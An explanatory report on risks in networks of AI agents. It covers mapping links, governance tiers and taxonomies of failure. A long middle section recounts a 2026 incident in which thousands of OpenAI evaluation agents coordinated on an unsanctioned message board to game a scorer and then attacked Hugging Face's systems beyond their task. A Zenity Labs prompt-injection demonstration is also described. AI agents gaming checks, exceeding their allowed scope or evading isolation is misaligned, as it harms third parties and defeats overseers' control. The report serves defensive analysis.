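# Coordination risks in networks of AI agents: how to identify, state and control technical, operational and social failures

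## What an agent network is and how its risks stay hidden

An agent network is a group of two or more AI agents that can affect what each other knows or does. The agents may belong to one company or to several. They exchange messages, share files, pass each other work, and sometimes buy and sell. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company taking on a new employee, where a human resources agent processes the hire, an IT agent provides access to the company's systems, and a finance agent sets up the pay. Coordination risk is the possibility of harm from how such agents interact, rather than from one agent alone. The source of the harm can be technical (the software that connects the agents), operational (how people run and supervise them) or social (how the agents influence and compete with one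 another).

### Agents, principals and links

An agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by repeating three steps: the model plans how to make progress, the software around it carries out an action through a tool, such as a web search, a calendar entry or a payment, and the model observes the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from mere prompts or workflows by this loop. It adds that "plan" describes what the output looks like and doesn't imply human-like thought. The loop lets an agent try a second route when the first one fails, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do.

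An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal who gives an agent a goal on Monday may not know which steps it is taking on Wednesday, and may by then want something else. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, describe human intent as becoming more abstract and further removed in time from what the system does.

An invented example illustrates the other terms. Leah works for an architecture practice and Omar for a building contractor, and each uses a scheduling application with an agent in it. Leah asks her agent to arrange an hour with Omar next week. It checks her diary and sends Omar's agent a message proposing Tuesday at ten. Omar's agent checks his diary and replies. Omar's agent is a counterparty to Leah's firm, which means the firm deals with it but does not govern it. Once the two agents have agreed on a time, Leah's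 agent asks a third agent to find a room and gives it the date and the number of people. Passing on a task with its information in this way is a handoff. If Leah's agent also allows the third agent to charge up to £80 to the project, it has delegated, because it has passed on some authority with the task. A mistake in the handoff could leave Leah with the wrong room, and with delegation the project could also be charged for it.

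A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. The message about Tuesday is a link, and so is the project calendar that the two firms share, even though the agents don't address their entries to each other. Coordination through a shared calendar or file is easy to overlook. Somebody can log a message with its sender, recipient and time, but a shared entry has no particular recipient. It affects any agent that opens it later, including agents that the writer's owner has never heard of.

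*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the 2026 study, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and that something had corrupted it, and the whole group began trying to recover it. People repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such failures happen, but the mechanism requires only a file that several agents can open.

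Two protocols standardise much of how agents connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives an agent a common way to reach tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Google's Agent2Agent gives it a common way to reach another agent and pass it a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both among current efforts to standardise how agents communicate. The protocols govern the form of an exchange, so a request can be well formed and still be foolish. Two agents can also be linked without using Agent2Agent, for example when both use the Model Context Protocol to write to the same calendar.

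The options for managing a link depend on its governance tier, which is how much common authority covers the two agents it connects.

### Why safe agents need not form a safe network

Suppose Leah's and Omar's agents both follow the sensible rule of placing a provisional hold on an hour in the shared calendar before proposing it, so that nobody else takes it. Both also never accept an hour that somebody else's entry already fills. Leah's agent holds Tuesday at ten and proposes it. Omar's agent finds the entry at ten, declines, then holds eleven and proposes that. Leah's agent finds the entry at eleven, and the cycle repeats. By the time a person looks, the week is full of holds for a meeting that has not been agreed, and nobody else on the project can book anything.

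The fault lies in how the two agents interact, since neither broke a rule. Each would pass a test against an ordinary calendar because it never double-books or accepts a busy hour.

The central claim about agent networks is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents" (Reid and colleagues, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying several agents test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even where each agent has passed its own evaluation.

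Better tests of each agent can't show whether a network is safe, partly because a tester who examines one agent has to decide what it will read. In a network, other agents write what it reads, partly in response to what it has just done. To cover that in a test of one agent, the tester would have to predict the behaviour of all the others, which amounts to testing the network.

Testing each agent separately also cannot show how often agents will fail together. Suppose three agents check each invoice in turn, and each misses 5 per cent of the false ones in tests. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one false invoice in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they run on the same language model and miss exactly the same invoices, all three will miss one in 20. Each agent's test result is 5 per cent in both cases, so the tester cannot tell whether the three agents together are far better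 than a single checker or no better. Bengio and colleagues warn of such correlated failures where agents share a base model or the same tools.

Some harms appear only when the actions of many agents are added together. One agent with a spending limit of £500 may be harmless, but forty such agents can spend £20,000 in a morning.

Safe agents can form an unsafe network, but they don't always. Some guarantees still hold when agents are connected. For example, if ordinary code blocks every payment above £500, whatever the model writes, it will still block them when the agent joins a network. Some designs also leave little room for agents to confuse each other. In their talks with industry, Reid and colleagues found systems in which one agent receives a customer's query and passes it, with the whole original context, to a single specialist. Often only one agent is active at a time. They see minimal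 scope for miscommunication in these systems. Tests of single agents are still necessary, because many network failures begin with one agent's ordinary mistake, which the others then repeat or enlarge.

Sceptics would be partly right to say that these risks are nothing new, since organisations have always had to get reliable work out of unreliable members. The department says that none of the failures in the study is entirely new, but further down the same page it refers to entirely new types of failure. The two statements are compatible if the second means new in comparison with a lone agent. Collusion over prices, for example, has a long human history but requires at least two parties. Old remedies such as separating duties and keeping audit trails carry over to agent networks. Reid and colleagues argue that the assumptions that people have time to step in and that members of a workforce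 think independently carry over less well. A firm can run hundreds of copies of one agent, all with the same flaw.

### Optimistic assurances and explicit risk statements

Someone who asks whether an application is safe to connect may be told, "Our agents are tested and supervised." Even if that is true, it is an optimistic assurance, a claim of safety that leaves out the conditions under which it fails or how anyone tested it. Leah's firm could give this assurance in good faith while the calendar fills up.

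The same firm could instead have answered, "When our agent and the contractor's agent both place holds on the shared calendar, they can block it for everyone else. We ran the two together on fifty trial bookings, and we now delete holds after ten minutes. We have not tried it with a third firm." This answer sounds worse than the first but is far more useful, because the firm states when the failure can happen and where its testing stopped. A full risk entry would also name an owner and estimate the remaining risk.

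An agent that has worked well under human supervision may be less reliable when connected to other agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use between July and October 2025. Where respondents named the primary users, 92.5 per cent of the systems served people and only about 8 per cent served other software. About 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation. So when a firm reports that its agent has behaved well for a year, a person was probably reading the output all that time, and the good record came partly from that check. If the agent's output then goes to another agent instead, the second agent may miss problems the person would have noticed.

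Two surveys from 2026, each commissioned by a software company with something to sell, show how much a general assurance about agents can differ from the answer to a specific question. In SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), 93 per cent of 1,000 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Germany said that they had an agent policy covering all or most of the business. Dataiku asked 685 chief information officers in eight countries whether their organisation could reliably identify and contain a problem agent, across its different environments, within one to two hours. Ten per cent said yes, according to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). The surveys asked different people, so one figure should not be subtracted from the other. But an organisation can have a policy and still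 see almost any outcome, whereas a two-hour limit is a standard it can fail to meet. In Dataiku's survey, 80 per cent of the officers in the United Arab Emirates had seen an agent act against business intent or policy while staying within its technical parameters, so the agent might well have passed its tests.

According to Tang and Saadé, the main danger is that people keep trusting what agents can do while the risks of the wider system remain unaddressed, or even undetermined.

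### How common agent networks are

Deliberately built agent networks are still uncommon. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found coordination by design to be "rare". Organisations had plenty of agents but were not connecting them. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Programming was an exception, since commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents working for different people in one organisation can also interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, so the findings reflect the views of a small group, though probably a well-placed one.

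Surveys from later in 2026 mostly agree that few companies make advanced use of coordinated agents, once differences in their questions are taken into account. Between April and June, Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at American organisations that were at least piloting agents. Only 15 per cent had reached what the firm calls scaled, orchestrated, multi-agent adoption, and 42 per cent were still testing a few agents or had only a few deployments underway. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, and 9 per cent said that their companies use agents able to coordinate work safely between different corporate applications, according to Sostav's Russian-language report, *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. SnapLogic's figure was 85 per cent, but it combines firms that deploy agents at scale with firms that call themselves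 fully prepared to, and it covers agents in general, whether or not they are connected. All three companies sell services or software in this market, so the low figures, which don't make anyone look good, deserve somewhat more trust than the high one.

A quarter of Deloitte's respondents expect agents to coordinate across functions within two years, and 58 per cent within four. In the Dataiku survey, 62 per cent of the Emirati officers reported that their firms already had more than 50 agents at work. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, and two agents can become linked without anyone designing the link.

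There is less evidence about how such networks fail in real use than about how many there are. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on failures limited, and much of what researchers know comes from experiments. A large case outside the laboratory followed that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, coordinating through an internal software tool that nobody had designed for communication between agents. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries. A cybersecurity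 evaluation is very different from a scheduling application, and one incident can't show how often such failures happen. Still, OpenAI governed all the agents, and the link they used would not have appeared on any diagram of their intended communication.

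## Mapping every link, including those nobody designed

People tend to diagram the agent network they meant to build, so their diagrams omit the links nobody intended. To find those links, they have to work from what each agent can read, write and start, regardless of what its designers expected it to do.

### The mapping procedure

The map starts with a list of the agents, including the copies that each can start. Reid and colleagues count every running copy as an agent in its own right, because each works from its own context (the text available to its model) and behaves separately. If Leah's agent can start helpers to search for rooms, the list should include how many it can run at once and whether the helpers can start more. Helpers can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. A language model hosted by a supplier doesn't need its own entry, since Reid and colleagues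 treat the firm and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

Next, the map should name each agent's principal. This is difficult when an agent logs in through a shared account, or serves several people without recording whose task it is doing. If the room-finding agent works for the whole practice, its entry should say so and explain how to tell Leah's bookings from a colleague's. If nobody knows, the entry should leave that part blank, which is more useful than a guess.

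The map should then record everything through which the agents can affect one another: message channels, shared stores, tools, and each agent's permissions on them, including any authority it can delegate. For each store, it should list who can write to it and who can read it, because a link runs from every writer to every reader. Stores include folders, calendars, databases and any memory that agents keep between tasks. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary, which means controlling who can use it and checking what comes out of it. A shared budget also links agents. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that draw on one daily pool of credits for an online service. When some use it freely, the credits run out and all the agents stall.

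The next step is to mark the links that can change while the system runs and record what limits those changes. The last step is to name who governs each link, which should be somebody who can close it.

### Why diagrams undercount

Twelve agents form 66 possible pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). Suppose a designer draws the nine message routes that the agents need for their work and assumes the other 57 pairs are separate. Then someone gives all twelve agents read and write access to one folder. This adds a box and twelve lines to the diagram, but it links all 66 pairs, because every agent can now affect every other through the folder.

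It helps to count the two directions separately. If twelve agents can all read and write the folder, they have 132 one-way links through it. If only one can write and the other eleven can only read, there are 11. Removing unneeded write access is therefore a simple way to shrink a network, but it is easy to miss on a diagram that shows only who uses the folder.

If each of the twelve agents can start three copies as helpers, there may be 48 agents at work and 1,128 pairs. That is too many to check one by one, which is a good reason to list the stores and their permissions instead.

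Links also form chains. Leah's agent might copy a note from the project calendar into the practice's own folder, where an agent with no access to the calendar reads it. You can find such routes by picking an agent, marking everything it can write to and every agent that reads any of those things, then repeating this from each newly marked agent until no new ones appear.

### Links that appear while the system runs

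A complete map can quickly become wrong if agents form new links. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor any agent that can open new channels, reach outside infrastructure or follow references from a counterparty while it is running. Suppose Omar's agent replies to a proposed time with the address of a different booking service and suggests continuing there. If Leah's agent follows the address, any agreement between the two firms about their shared calendar no longer covers the conversation. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape, where the substrate is the shared medium that a link depends on, such as a network or a file system.

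In a demonstration, security researchers at Zenity Labs used planted text to make an agent set up a new chat connection. A bot running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, then accepted messages over that connection from a bot the attacker controlled. This proof of concept shows that such a link can appear, but does not measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

Links also appear without any attacker. When a project manager shares the folder with a new subcontractor, the subcontractor's agent can read it too. Reid and colleagues found in their consultations that software suppliers are building agents into everyday office programs. An update could therefore add an agent to a network without anyone at the firm deciding to deploy it.

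For a link of this kind, the limits matter more than the present state, so it is useful to record which outside addresses the agent can reach, who can add a member to the folder, and how many copies can run. Reid and colleagues suggest restricting an agent to a fixed list of approved services and treating any address that a counterparty supplies as content the agent can read but that cannot redirect it. With such a list, the person making the map can at least write down where new links could lead.

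### Who governs each link

Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers in their August 2026 study. Wibowo and Polyzos divide networks into two types, closed systems under one point of control and open systems where agents from different developers interact. The extra tier is useful because two firms can do business under a contract that binds both while neither controls the other.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can specify, inspect and monitor any of them, intervene when it chooses, and restore its own files to an earlier state.

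Under federated governance, several organisations each govern their own agents but accept common rules and use shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. An organisation can inspect its counterparty's agents only as far as their agreement allows. It can always stop its own agent, but it needs the other party, or whoever runs the shared system, to stop anyone else's. Reversing an action is harder still, because once an agent has made a commitment or sent data across the boundary, its owner can't undo that alone. The owner has to rely on cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agents. "Organisation" can also mean a division or a team here, so two departments of one company may be in this tier.

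In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents. An organisation can see what a counterparty sends and can end its own side of the exchange, but it may not know whom to ask for anything more. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate there. An organisation can restrict its agent to narrow goals and few tools, or let it deal only with agents that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards. The second approach depends on shared infrastructure that is not yet widely established.

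One application can have links in all three tiers. Assuming that the project contract between Leah's and Omar's firms covers their agents, part of her firm's map might look like this:

| Link | Governance tier | Her firm can inspect | Her firm can stop | Her firm can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff to its own room-finding agent | One organisation | Both agents' logs | Either agent | Anything still inside the firm |
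| Project calendar shared with Omar's firm | Shared rules | Its own agent, plus the records that the contract makes Omar's firm provide | Its own agent; it must ask about Omar's | Its own entries; the rest by agreement |
| Enquiry chat on its public website | Open environment | The text that arrives | Its own side of the exchange | Only what has not left the firm |

The tier depends on the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share. The enquiry chat alone therefore exposes the whole application to the risks of an open environment if content entering the chat can reach the other agents.

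### The "human customer" who is an agent

The enquiry chat is also the link that a designer is most likely to leave off the map, because the designer counts one agent and one person and concludes that there is no agent network. If a client asks his own assistant to arrange the meeting, or uses a browser with an agent in it, the same kind of text arrives in the same box, but an independently governed agent is now part of the system. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place such systems in the first tier. The designer may also have relied, without writing it down, on the person at the other end to notice an absurd offer and ask about it.

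According to Reid and colleagues, consumers' agents are starting to use services that companies built for people. A consumer can decide to use an agent without asking a risk department. Suppliers may start using agents too. Pactum, which makes negotiating agents, already runs them for Walmart, but people currently represent the suppliers in those negotiations. If a supplier gives that job to an agent, Walmart has a new link between agents to map, even though it has changed nothing itself.

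A known customer who has accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to keep them belongs in the shared-rules tier. Reid and colleagues put customers who have not logged in, or who may ignore the terms, in the open tier. If a firm cannot check whether a customer is a person or an agent, the honest entry is "person or agent, unknown".

### The network missing from OpenAI's map

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must attack a given program through one specified weakness. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and OpenAI meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at the company studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt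 (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents sent at least 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used it went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

The board was inside an internal repository that the agents fetched software packages from. A diagram would have shown it as a tool with a line to each agent. The repository was also storage that all the agents shared, and as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, its makers had not designed it to keep different users' activity separate.

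The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help to any other agents that might be there. (ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.) Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many had the same problem, and they began to pool their work on getting the automated scorer to pass tasks that none of them could do.

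Within a day the board had something like a management structure. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Agents set up mailboxes and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some started signing their messages cryptographically. These conventions sometimes failed, as when one agent allowed about forty seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

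Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the other agents. A tester who examined just one of those agents might have seen only a crashed run.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint work. The agents' main aim, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, was to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. They were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. A single agent with that mistaken belief would have wasted its own run, but on the board hundreds of agents based their work on it.

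OpenAI had earlier chances to map the link. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their heavy use of the repository caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which it says erased the messages. But the agents still shared the repository, and by the afternoon of 8 July they were communicating through the new copy. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

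OpenAI was in the strongest tier because it had the power to inspect and stop every agent involved, but it first had to know where to look. Once the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face, which governed none of them, had to lock them out itself.

The case is unusual in some ways. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaborating with others. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public details, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. The investigators also had to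 leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The message counts are more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did, because the counts come from a copy of the board itself.

Even the map drawn afterwards is incomplete. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository, but the investigators also found agents exchanging files outside the repository, on external services.

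### Signs that a map is incomplete

The clearest sign of an unmapped link is that an agent has information no mapped link could have given it. If the room-finding agent mentions a delay that appears only in the files of Omar's firm, the map is missing a route from those files to the agent.

Unexplained load on a shared service is another sign, as in the outage of 4 July. Entries in a store that don't look like its normal contents are also a sign. When the investigators examined the part of the repository that held the main board, they found about 1.2 million entries belonging to messages and files. On a first inspection, fewer than 5 per cent of the millions of other entries looked like ordinary use. Anyone who had read a page of it at random would probably have started asking questions.

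Agents that change course together without a common instruction may be reading the same thing. On 11 July, hundreds of agents moved to the Hugging Face attack within hours. In a scheduling application, several agents might all begin to avoid Tuesdays. That could have an innocent cause, such as a public holiday or the habits of a shared model, so the pattern is a reason to look for a link but doesn't prove that one exists.

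Other, more ordinary signs also suggest that the map is incomplete. The supplier may bill for more running agents than the list contains. A customer may answer long questions in two seconds at four in the morning, which suggests that an agent is replying. Two people at the firm, asked separately who can write to the project folder, may give different answers. And if every link on the map was designed deliberately, the person who drew it probably copied the design documents without checking the permissions.

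## Sorting risks into technical, operational and social

Once a firm has mapped its links, it can ask how each one might fail. Sorting the failures into technical, operational and social ones helps the firm see who has to act and whether it has overlooked a whole class. An engineer can fix a technical failure, such as an incorrect message format. An operational failure, such as a neglected agent without an owner, may need a manager. Neither the engineer nor the manager can stop a social failure in which a dozen firms' agents follow one another's prices upwards.

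### What belongs in each class

The classes differ in where the fault lies. In a technical failure, the fault is in the messages, models, software or permission checks that connect the agents. For example, an agent might misread a date or accept an order without checking who sent it.

An operational failure occurs when people do not run or supervise the network properly, although the connections may work as designed. This class covers ownership, records, approvals, budgets, shutdown and recovery. Requiring a manager to approve four hundred requests a day is likely to cause an operational failure, however good the software is.

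A social failure is harm that comes from how agents influence, trust, imitate or compete with one another. It can happen even when every message arrives intact and every supervisor does their job. It includes harm to people outside the network, such as customers who pay more because sellers' agents have stopped undercutting each other. "Social" describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that agents have feelings or loyalties.

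The calendar full of provisional holds is a social failure because it came from how Leah's and Omar's agents reacted to each other. Software can fix it by deleting old holds automatically, so a failure's class doesn't depend on the kind of fix.

### A rule for mixed cases

Many failures involve more than one class. The rule is to classify such a failure by what was wrong at the earliest point in the sequence of events where a fix would have stopped it, and then to note the other classes involved. A fix counts only if somebody could have made it and the network could still have done its work. Otherwise the answer would always be never to connect the agents, or to use a model that makes no mistakes.

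The rule uses the earliest point because, with hindsight, a person could have caught almost any failure just before the damage, so classifying failures by the last missed chance would make nearly all of them operational. Early errors also tend to go uncorrected. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents planned, carried out and criticised tasks in turn. A flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

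Suppose Omar's agent proposes a site meeting on 03/04, meaning 3 April. Leah's agent reads this as 4 March and books a room for that day, and a colleague approves the £80 charge without checking the date. A message format that spells out the month would have prevented the mistake at the start, so the failure is technical. The entry should also note the operational class, because the colleague's review missed the mistake.

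In another case, an agent that arranges a weekly project meeting starts a helper to book the room. The project ends and the firm shuts the agent down, but the helper keeps booking the room for 13 more weeks, which costs £1,040. Each booking is correct and within the helper's permissions. The failure is operational because the earliest fix would have been to give the helper an owner and an end date when it started. It is also partly technical, because the agent did not pass a shutdown signal to its helper.

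People can disagree about how to classify some cases. Leah's practice asks three agents which scaffolding firm to hire, and they all write their answers in one file. One recommends a firm whose insurance has lapsed, the others agree, and the practice signs a contract with it. The IT manager calls this technical, because the agents run on the same model and may share a blind spot. The project architect calls it social, because the agents could read each other's answers and may have copied them. The office manager calls it operational, because nobody asked for the insurance certificate.

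The missing certificate check comes last in the sequence, so the operational class goes in the notes. The IT manager and the architect disagree about a fact that the practice can test by running the agents again, perhaps twenty times, with each agent's answers hidden from the others. If two of the three usually reject the uninsured firm, copying had turned one agent's mistake into a majority, and the failure is social. If all three keep choosing it, they probably share a flaw that a different model might have avoided, and the failure is technical. If the results are mixed, the dispute stays open and the entry should name both classes. The office manager may still have the best control, since a certificate check would have prevented the contract either way.

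### What published taxonomies sort on

Published taxonomies of agent failures mostly sort by different criteria, which can make them seem to contradict each other. Some list both failures and risk factors, which are conditions that make failures more likely.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort on the agents' goals and on whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination means that agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation where it is unwanted, as between competing sellers. They add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

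- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the group;
- selection pressures, where training or users' choices favour bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents can't make credible promises;
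- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that its members lack;
- multi-agent security, meaning the new openings that a network gives to attackers.

This scheme is most useful where interests differ. It has no category for a neglected approval queue or a failed shutdown, partly because Hammond and colleagues write mainly from a technical perspective and treat governance as an implication of the risks. They also acknowledge that some risks come from agents' general incompetence or vulnerability, whatever the agents' goals.

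The 2025 study by Reid and colleagues sorts risks within a single organisation by how the failure happens. Its six failure modes are cascading errors, failed communication, monoculture collapse (agents built on similar models fail together), conformity bias (agents reinforce each other's errors), deficient theory of mind (an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do) and mixed motives (agents pursue aims that are sensible individually but produce a poor joint result).

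In 2026 Reid and colleagues moved to a grid that also sorts risks by who can act. It sets the three governance tiers against four types of failure: miscoordination, propagation and contagion, strategic and incentive failures, and infrastructure and environment failures. Ten of the twelve cells have entries, because the last two types appear only where more than one authority governs the agents. Separately, the study covers failures in four governance practices: tracing who caused an outcome, authorising actions, overseeing agents and evaluating them.

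The earlier study classifies monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives as failure modes, while the later one classifies them as risk factors. Either label is defensible. If three agents agree too readily and a bad contract results, an analyst could call their conformity the failure or its cause, depending on whether the analyst is studying the agreement or the contract.

Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy sorts failures by whether they damage security (the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity) or safety (harm to users or society), and by whether they are unique to agents or already known from other AI systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, adds seven categories: compromised components from outside suppliers, goal hijacking, false claims of identity or permission between agents, visual attacks on agents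 that operate a screen, early material that skews the rest of a session, abuse of plug-ins and the Model Context Protocol, and disclosure of an agent's inner workings.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also focuses mainly on attackers. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, and its list groups problems largely by what an attacker can exploit, such as an agent's goals, tools, credentials or memory. The list also includes cascading failures, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows, so they can occur without an attacker.

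*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts risks by the level at which a system fails: technical components, the operational loop, the agent's conduct, or the network with its governance. "Operational" has a different meaning here, because the loop is an agent's own cycle of sensing, thinking and acting. An agent that retries a task without limit is therefore an operational-loop failure, even if everybody supervising it has done their job.

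They point out that a severe incident, such as agents escaping from cyber evaluations, may span all four levels. The sorting rule still places the 2026 attack on Hugging Face in one main class, technical, because the earliest available fix was to keep the agents' activity separate in their shared package repository. The failure was also partly operational, because OpenAI missed warning signs, and partly social, because hundreds of agents built on one mistaken belief.

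*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers only harm that arises from interaction between AI systems and could affect a large part of society. It uses invented scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system to identify five patterns: trading agents move together and make prices volatile; sellers' agents collude without an explicit agreement; mixtures of different agents make markets chaotic; agents develop their own ways of communicating; and agents end up scoring people though no one set up a scoring system.

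### How the categories fit the three classes

The table places each taxonomy's main categories in the class where most of their cases would go under the sorting rule. A category fits badly when its ordinary cases fall into different classes or when a single agent can produce them. Someone else could reasonably place a few categories differently.

| Taxonomy | Technical | Operational | Social | Fits badly |
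|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Multi-agent security | None | Conflict; collusion; most of the risk factors | Miscoordination (unclear messages or clashing habits); network effects |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Cascading errors; failed communication; monoculture collapse | None | Conformity bias; mixed motives | Deficient theory of mind (a model's weakness that shows only in dealings with others) |
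| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Miscoordination | Failures in attribution, oversight and evaluation | Strategic and incentive failures | Propagation (copied errors and false agreement); environment failures (unapproved channels and unstable markets); authorisation (failed permission checks and missed shutdowns) |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Most security failures, such as impersonation and memory poisoning | Bypassing of human approval | Safety failures that harm society | Bias and hallucination, which need only one agent |
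| Microsoft, 2026 additions | Six of the seven | None | None | False claims between agents (misplaced trust, but also a missing identity check) |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Goal hijack; tool misuse; identity abuse; supply chain; code execution; memory poisoning; insecure messages | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None | Cascading failures; rogue agents |
| Pan and colleagues, 2026 | Component failures | None | None | Operational loop (endless retries and late escalation); conduct; network and governance (all three classes) |
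| Darius and colleagues, five patterns | None | None | Herding; collusion; chaotic markets; social scoring | Agents' own communication (changed messages that people may be unable to supervise) |

A firm that used only OWASP's list would be well prepared for a poisoned memory but might miss the calendar full of holds. If it used only the scheme from Hammond and colleagues, it could overlook the helper that nobody shut down. The 2026 grid is the only one here that covers operational failures at length. Using it with OWASP's list would cover all three classes and add detail about attacks.

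Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Sorting failure modes into classes therefore doesn't show which ones deserve the most effort. A class with fifteen entries may matter less to a particular firm than a class with one.

### Objections to taxonomies

The classes overlap, so sorting is partly arbitrary. Hammond and colleagues say that their risk factors are not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive. Overlap does little harm when the purpose is to find failures, because a failure that comes up twice is still found. It matters more when failures are counted. If a firm reports twelve technical failures and three social ones, the totals partly reflect how its staff classify failures. Recording the other classes that each failure touches makes the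 totals easier to interpret. Two people may still classify a failure differently, but this matters little if they would choose the same controls.

People may also tick off the categories without thinking about their own network. Microsoft calls its update "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells readers to ask of each category whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. But people can ignore this advice, and there are incentives to use a list badly. OWASP, for example, launched its Top 10 with a challenge that offers organisations recognition and certification for putting it into practice.

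A better safeguard is to require a reason with every answer, because "Collusion: not applicable" could mean that nobody thought about it. A colleague can check a fuller answer, such as "Collusion: not applicable, because our agent neither sets prices nor makes bids", which becomes false as soon as the agent starts to bid.

The hardest objection to answer is that taxonomies may reflect what researchers can imagine or reproduce in a laboratory and miss what goes wrong in use. Reid and colleagues say that data on real failures remain scarce. Public databases mostly record harms that are already public, while organisations tend to keep quiet about the subtler failures they find internally. The patterns that Darius and colleagues identify come from constructed scenarios. They also argue that systemic risks depend on the domain, so a pattern found in an electricity market may not carry over to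 scheduling. Even OWASP, which insists that its risks are not theoretical, names example incidents in its announcement for only six of the ten categories. The four without examples include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, the two categories that most clearly need a network.

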